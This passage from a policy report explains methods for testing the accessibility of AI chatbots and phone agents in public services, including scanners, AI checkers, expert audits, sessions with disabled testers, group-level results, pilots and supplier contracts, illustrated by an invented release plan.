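AI agents can find more faults because they operate the page as well as reading its code. Mishra and colleagues gave each of 40 agents one WCAG criterion and tools such as simulated key presses. The agents found 67 of the 78 faults (86%), including nine of the ten keyboard faults, all of which axe-core had missed. They also reported 53 faults that were not in the experts' reports. Some may be real, since the experts reported only what they noticed on the version they saw, but a person would have to check each one.

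Zhong and colleagues' own system had fewer false alarms, about 7% of its findings, and found 79% of the faults that experts had marked on 54 real pages. But it found only about half of the faults in keyboard use and in messages to the user, and the second group includes unannounced chatbot replies. With the cheapest model, each check cost about one US cent. At that price an agency can use both a scanner and an AI agent, provided that a person reviews the agent's findings.

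### Expert audits

An auditor works through the WCAG criteria by hand with a keyboard, a screen reader, magnification and voice control, and can judge things that can't be checked by a fixed rule, such as whether a description fits the picture. An audit costs between £8,000 and £30,000 and takes two to four weeks, according to *Test for accessibility*, guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra. The guidance advises teams to book the audit six to eight weeks before launch, to leave time to fix what the auditor finds.

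DWP's *Known accessibility issues* lists several faults that appear only with particular combinations of software. A screen reader set to British English may read "P45", the form people get when they leave a job, as "45p", a sum of money. After an update to Apple's Safari browser, VoiceOver stopped announcing some error messages automatically, although DWP had changed nothing. One standard GOV.UK component looks like a link but does not respond to the link commands in Dragon, a voice control program. An audit with one browser and one screen reader is therefore weak evidence of how a service will work with a different pair months later.

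Experts also disagree. In Zhong and colleagues' study, an accessibility expert and a researcher judged the same 211 page elements and differed on 14. A bigger limitation is that the guidelines miss many problems. In 2012 Christopher Power and colleagues watched 32 blind people use 16 websites and found that WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems the users ran into, a result that *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) and Mishra and colleagues both cite. WCAG has gained criteria since then, but an auditor who follows it perfectly will still pass some pages that blind people struggle with.

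### Task sessions with disabled people

The other half appears when disabled people try to complete a task. In a task session, a researcher asks someone to find out, for example, when their next payment is due, and then watches without helping. The researcher records whether the person finishes, whether the result is right, how long it takes and what goes wrong. Blind users of the Turkish banking chatbots found the silent replies and lost reading positions in sessions like these.

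The number of testers an agency needs depends on how common a barrier is and how likely the agency wants to be to find it. If a barrier affects a share p of users, the chance that one tester misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n testers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of users the barrier affects | Chance that five testers reveal it | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
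|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |

Five testers, the number designers often say is enough, will usually find a barrier that stops a third of people but miss one that stops a tenth. The formula behind these estimates assumes that the testers are a random sample of users and that the researcher recognises the barrier on seeing it, so the real chances of finding a barrier are lower.

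The formula shows why an agency should recruit testers by type of access need. Suppose that 5% of a service's disabled users operate it with a switch, and that a fault in the chat window stops 60% of them. The fault affects 3% of disabled users, so five testers picked at random from all disabled users have a 14% chance of revealing it, compared with 99% for five switch users. The Department for Education advises teams to estimate how many of their users might be disabled, to help decide whom to test with. One person can represent several needs, which reduces the number of testers needed.

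"Screen reader user" is also too broad a category, since beginners may fail where experienced users succeed. Test sessions can make a service seem easier to use than it is, because a tester with a researcher in the room will often keep trying for ten minutes when at home they would have given up after two.

As a rough, invented example, an agency could pay 30 people £75 each and a researcher £500 a day for 15 days. The total would be £9,750, about the price of a cheap audit.

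### Results by group

Sessions with 30 people show why a service fails but give poor estimates of how often. To estimate the failure rate, an agency can test the AI model separately from the rest of the service, using hundreds or thousands of inputs for which the agency already knows the correct results. It can test a speech recogniser on recordings of people with and without atypical speech, and a chatbot on questions as claimants write them, including ones that are short, misspelled or missing a fact that an exception depends on. Assessors then score the output.

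The agency has to report the scores separately for each group, not only as an average like DWP's 97% for speech recognition. Suppose 2% of a service's users rely on assistive technology, and 47% of them complete a task, compared with 97% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.02 × 47% + 0.98 × 97%, which is 96%. If the agency fixed every barrier and brought the first group up to 97%, the overall rate would rise by one point, so a manager who watches only that figure will see no reason to pay for the repairs.

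Testers may need to divide groups further, because speech recognisers work far better for people with mild dysarthria than for those with severe dysarthria. Small groups also give imprecise results. If 45 out of 50 people in a group succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Recording each person many times does not solve this, since 4,000 recordings from 40 people still cover only 40 voices.

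Missing data on disability is a real difficulty with live fraud models but much less of one in these tests, because paid participants can tell the agency about their disabilities. The computing costs little, and most of the money goes on recruiting people and having someone check the answers. These tests leave out everything between the model and the person, such as the chat window.

### Why one round is not enough for AI

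Unlike an ordinary web form, a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If an answer is wrong once in 20 attempts on average, a tester has to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. Software that looks for accessibility faults also varies. When Mishra and colleagues ran the same agents on the same pages twice, 9 of the 250 verdicts differed.

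The model may also change after launch, because suppliers replace models every few months, sometimes without the buyer asking. Zhong and colleagues tried four different models inside GenA11y, an existing AI checker, and the share of real faults it found varied by 23 percentage points. A department whose chatbot passed its tests on one model therefore has little idea how it will do on the next. The department can find out by rerunning a fixed set of questions after each change, and adding new ones so that nobody tunes the system to the old set.

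AI also produces new content after an audit. An auditor may check a chat with three short paragraphs, and a week later the model may answer a question about payment rates with an eight-row table that a screen reader reads in the wrong order. Testers should therefore prompt the chatbot for each kind of reply it can give, including a table, a very long answer, several links and a refusal.

Some test scripts should run to 20 or 30 messages, with breaks, because single-question tests would miss problems that appear in long conversations. Someone with a learning disability may ask for short sentences and get them for five replies, then receive a dense paragraph in the twentieth, when the request is far back in the conversation and has less influence on the model. Someone with fatigue may stop for an hour and return to find that the session has closed.

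### A limited live pilot

In a pilot, a small share of real users get the new service while everybody else keeps the old one. This shows how the service works on bad phone lines, in noisy rooms and for people who are frightened about money, conditions that no test session fully reproduces.

A pilot's results depend heavily on who takes part. GOV.UK Chat's users choose to switch it on, and people who expect trouble with a chatbot probably leave it off. An agency can avoid this bias by offering the service to a random selection of people and letting anyone opt out. It should count those who opt out as part of the group that was offered the service. Otherwise, the results will leave out people who quit because they could not use the service, and the pilot will look more successful than it was.

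Agencies learn least from pilots about the smallest groups. If a phone line takes 100,000 calls a month and sends 5% of them to the new system, only 50 of those 5,000 calls come from a group that makes up 1% of callers. A pilot also misses people who have already given up phoning. It is the only one of the five methods in which a failure can cost someone money, which is a good reason to do it last and keep it small.

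### What existing guidance specifies

The fullest guidance is Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). It is a National Standard of Canada and came out on the International Day of Persons with Disabilities, as the agency announced in Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*. It is voluntary, although the agency can recommend its standards to the responsible minister. An organisation that adopts it has to do the following, among many other things:

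- Before buying an AI system, have neutral experts verify that it meets the accessibility and equity criteria, and put a clause in the contract that allows the organisation to end it if performance gets worse.
- Before using the system, pay disabled people or their organisations fairly to test it and to assess its likely effects.
- Report performance separately for disabled people, and tune the system to work comparably well for them.
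- Keep a public register of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers.
- Stop using the system if it no longer meets the criteria, until someone fixes it.

The standard does not specify how many testers are enough or how close two results must be to count as comparable. Its drafters left this open deliberately because they think people's needs vary too much, and AI changes too fast, for precise technical requirements. They promise more precise guidance later. They also want organisations to agree thresholds for unacceptable risk with national disability organisations. This is a sensible way to set thresholds, but a department that adopts the standard now still has to work them out itself.

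The UK government's Service Manual sets firmer deadlines. *Testing for accessibility* tells teams to meet WCAG 2.2 at level AA, test with disabled and older people, and check that the service works with common assistive technologies. They must get an audit and fix any issues before the public beta, the stage at which anyone can use the service. When the public beta begins, they must also publish an accessibility statement, according to *Making your service accessible*, from the same manual. After that, the manual calls for tests with every new feature. A team could follow this advice without retesting its chatbot when the supplier changes the model, because a new model is not a new feature.

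The New Zealand Government's *Accessibility and GenAI* tells agencies to involve disabled people from the first idea to deployment, build to the government's web standards, test with disabled people and monitor the system continuously. Its example is an imagined mother who uses a screen reader and settles a problem through a government chatbot one evening, without having to disclose her impairment. It refers readers to a Canadian technical guide for methods.

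Brunel University's *Delivering accessible AI for everyone in public services*, a policy brief by Fotios Spyridonis, argues that UK public bodies have legal duties but little guidance on keeping AI services accessible, and recommends standards for evaluating them. That seems right for the UK. Canada has shown what such a standard might require of an organisation, but an agency still needs sample sizes, pass marks and rules for stopping.

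### A release plan for an invented phone line

Suppose a department's phone line for disability benefits takes 100,000 calls a month. Callers use a keypad menu and then wait for an adviser. The department wants an AI agent to answer the calls. All the numbers in this plan are invented.

The test uses five tasks that matter to claimants. Callers have to find out when their next payment is due, report a new address, ask whether a hospital stay affects their benefit, request a form in large print, and reach a person. The hospital question is included because the right answer depends on how long the stay lasts, which the caller may not mention. A task counts as complete only if the result is correct, the caller had no help from anyone at home, and the call took less than 20 minutes.

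The scans and the audit cover the web pages and app around the line. For the line itself, the department recruits 60 people from each of several groups and pays them. Each person tries the tasks on both the old line and the new one, half of them starting with the old line, which makes the comparison fairer than using different people. (A full plan would add deaf callers who use relay services, people with aphasia and people who speak through a device.)

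The department sets two pass marks. The AI line must do at least as well as the old line for every group, and at least 90% of each group must succeed by some route, whether through the AI agent, the keypad or a person. The second mark is necessary because the old line may be so poor that matching it isn't good enough.

| Group | Old line | AI line | AI line with keypad and advisers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
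| Blind or low vision | 75% | 88% | 95% | Start pilot |
| Chronic pain or fatigue | 52% | 85% | 93% | Start pilot |
| Stammer | 72% | 77% | 92% | Start pilot |
| Mild dysarthria | 73% | 78% | 92% | Start pilot |
| Learning disability | 60% | 62% | 82% | Fix the transfer to advisers, then retest |
| Severe dysarthria | 42% | 15% | 70% | Use a separate route |

Across all 360 testers, the AI line's success rate is 68%, compared with 62% for the old line. If the department looked only at these overall rates, it would launch the AI line for everybody, and two-thirds of the callers with severe dysarthria who succeeded on the old line would fail on the new one. Instead, it lets people register for a direct route to a small team of trained advisers, who can also take typed calls. Callers with severe dysarthria had trouble with the old line too, so the team is worth setting up even if the department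 never launches the AI line.

With 60 people in a group, the table can show a large drop but not a small one. The department would need about 1,100 people in each of the two conditions to reliably distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 80%. The small gains for callers with a stammer or mild dysarthria might therefore be due to chance, and the pilot has to test whether they are real.

Before the pilot, the department also asks the agent 300 questions to which the correct answer is "yes, you can still claim". If the agent wrongly says no even once, the department sends it back to the supplier. If it never does, the department can be 95% confident that it makes this mistake less than 1% of the time.

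The pilot takes 5% of calls at random for eight weeks. Any caller can press 0 or ask for an adviser at any moment, and the agent offers one itself after a single failed attempt. The caller joins the same queue as everybody else, in the place they would have had if they had never spoken to the agent. The department writes down in advance what will make it stop:

- The whole pilot stops if a caller who mentions suicide, or having no money for food, does not reach a person.
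- The agent stops answering questions on a topic if it wrongly tells someone that they cannot claim.
- If a group's success rate falls ten points below the old line's in any month, staff listen to the calls within two working days and move that group back to the old line if the agent is at fault.
- If the supplier changes the model, the agent goes back through the earlier tests before it takes another call.

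The ten-point rule triggers a check rather than an automatic shutdown because success rates measured from few calls vary by chance. If a group's true success rate is 80% and 50 of its members call in a month, the measured rate will be 70% or lower about 6% of the time. With ten such groups, at least one would trigger a false alarm in nearly half of all months. If staff had to switch the agent off every time, they would soon start to ignore the rule.

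When testing ends, the department publishes the table, with the number of people behind each figure, and the pilot's results. It also lists the faults it has not fixed, with a repair date and a way around each one. It publishes all of this even if it cancels the project, because another department may be about to buy the same product.

### Launch first, or repair first?

Many digital teams would call this plan too slow. They argue that real use reveals faults no test finds, that software is easy to update, and that each month of delay harms the people the service would help. The last point is strong. If callers resembled the testers in the table, the AI line would complete about 5 more calls in every 100, or 5,000 a month. If 1% of callers have severe dysarthria, a launch for everybody would add only about 270 failed calls a month in that group. Judged by total completed calls alone, launching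 now would be better.

With the separate route in place, the department can launch for most callers and keep nearly all of the gain without the loss. The simple sum also counts all failures equally, but the 270 failures would fall on the same few people every month, and some of them would then have no way to contact the department at all.

Promises to fix accessibility problems after launch have a mixed record. The UK government's monitors found problems on nearly all the public websites they tested, according to *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*. By the end of the usual 12 weeks for repairs, 59% of the owners had fixed the problems or had a plan to do so soon. The rest had done neither, even though a regulator was waiting for their answer, and smaller organisations often lacked the staff. GOV.UK Chat also launched with a known keyboard fault,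 which is hard to reconcile with the Service Manual's rule that teams fix issues before the public beta.

Whether to launch with a fault should depend on whether people can get round it. Chat's keyboard users still had the GOV.UK website, so launching with that fault was a defensible, if poor, choice. Nobody can get round a face check that blocks their payment, or a formula that cuts their hours of care. Systems like these should be approved before launch, even if that delays launch by several months. Teams can shorten the delay by testing as they build. In research for the New Zealand government, practitioners reported that teams often address accessibility at the end of a project, when faults are expensive to repair.

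### Who does the testing, and for what

Disabled people in New Zealand told the same researchers that they were keen to take part in testing but needed fair payment. They were frustrated that services rarely improved after they described the problems, and many believed that consultation often led to nothing. When a service launches with faults, the people who run into them are in effect testing it without pay, usually while trying to claim something they need.

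Paying testers is easier than preventing token consultation, but a fee may count as earnings and affect a tester's own benefits claim, so a benefits department should explain the rules before anyone agrees to take part. A fair check for token consultation is whether the testers' findings could still have delayed the launch when they reported them. If the date was already fixed and the contract signed, the agency was only collecting evidence that it had consulted. An agency can show good faith by publishing each problem the testers raised and what it did about it.

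*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) suggests that AI models told to act as disabled people are a poor substitute for human testers, although they cost almost nothing and don't get tired. When photos were blurred to match a visual acuity of 20/165, people named 59% of the objects correctly and Google's Gemini model named 61%. When Gemini was instead given the clear photos and told that it had that acuity, it still named 98% to 99% correctly. The description made no difference in any of the 14 models. In other tests, models playing 56 people with low vision mostly repeated the eye-chart figure in their instructions, so they failed to identify the people who could see single letters but not read sentences.

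Simulated users can also reproduce stereotypes, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025). *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, warns that a model may play its part consistently but inaccurately, and that the consistency may make it more believable. The study supports a more modest use of simulation, which is to weed out bad designs early and save real participants' time. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) likewise treats simulation as a way to inspect designers' assumptions, not as a substitute for participation.

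In Chen's results, blurring the photo worked on average and describing the blur did not, which suggests that a team should alter what the system receives. For example, it could insert four-second silences into recorded calls to see whether the agent interrupts, or send the calls through a narrow phone signal. However, the altered input matched groups and not individuals. In the reading test, a filter that imitated each person's eyesight got the average about right but was less accurate for individual readers than a simple rule of thumb.

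### What buyers can demand from suppliers

Most agencies will buy their AI rather than build it, so these tests are much more useful before a contract is signed than after. Government staff in the New Zealand research said suppliers often failed to meet accessibility standards, and that fixing the problems was difficult and expensive. Suppliers said decision-makers thought accessibility cost too much and sometimes preferred extra features. Both accounts are plausible, and in both the buyer never made accessibility a condition of the sale.

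A large department can ask each bidder to run the same set of recordings and publish the error rates by group, or run the set itself through the bidder's system, which does not require the bidder to reveal trade secrets. The contract can require the supplier to give notice of a new model, keep the old one available during retesting and repair serious faults without charge. Accessibility Standards Canada's clause on ending a contract can help the department enforce these terms.

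A small council has less power over a company that sells the same phone agent to hundreds of customers, and may have to accept the product as it is or go without. Councils could buy jointly or reuse one another's test results, which is another reason to publish them. The New Zealand research proposes a central government team with a panel of disabled testers whom any agency can book. Such a team would probably help a council with no researchers of its own more than another guideline would, because it would give the council a list of the people who could not use the product.
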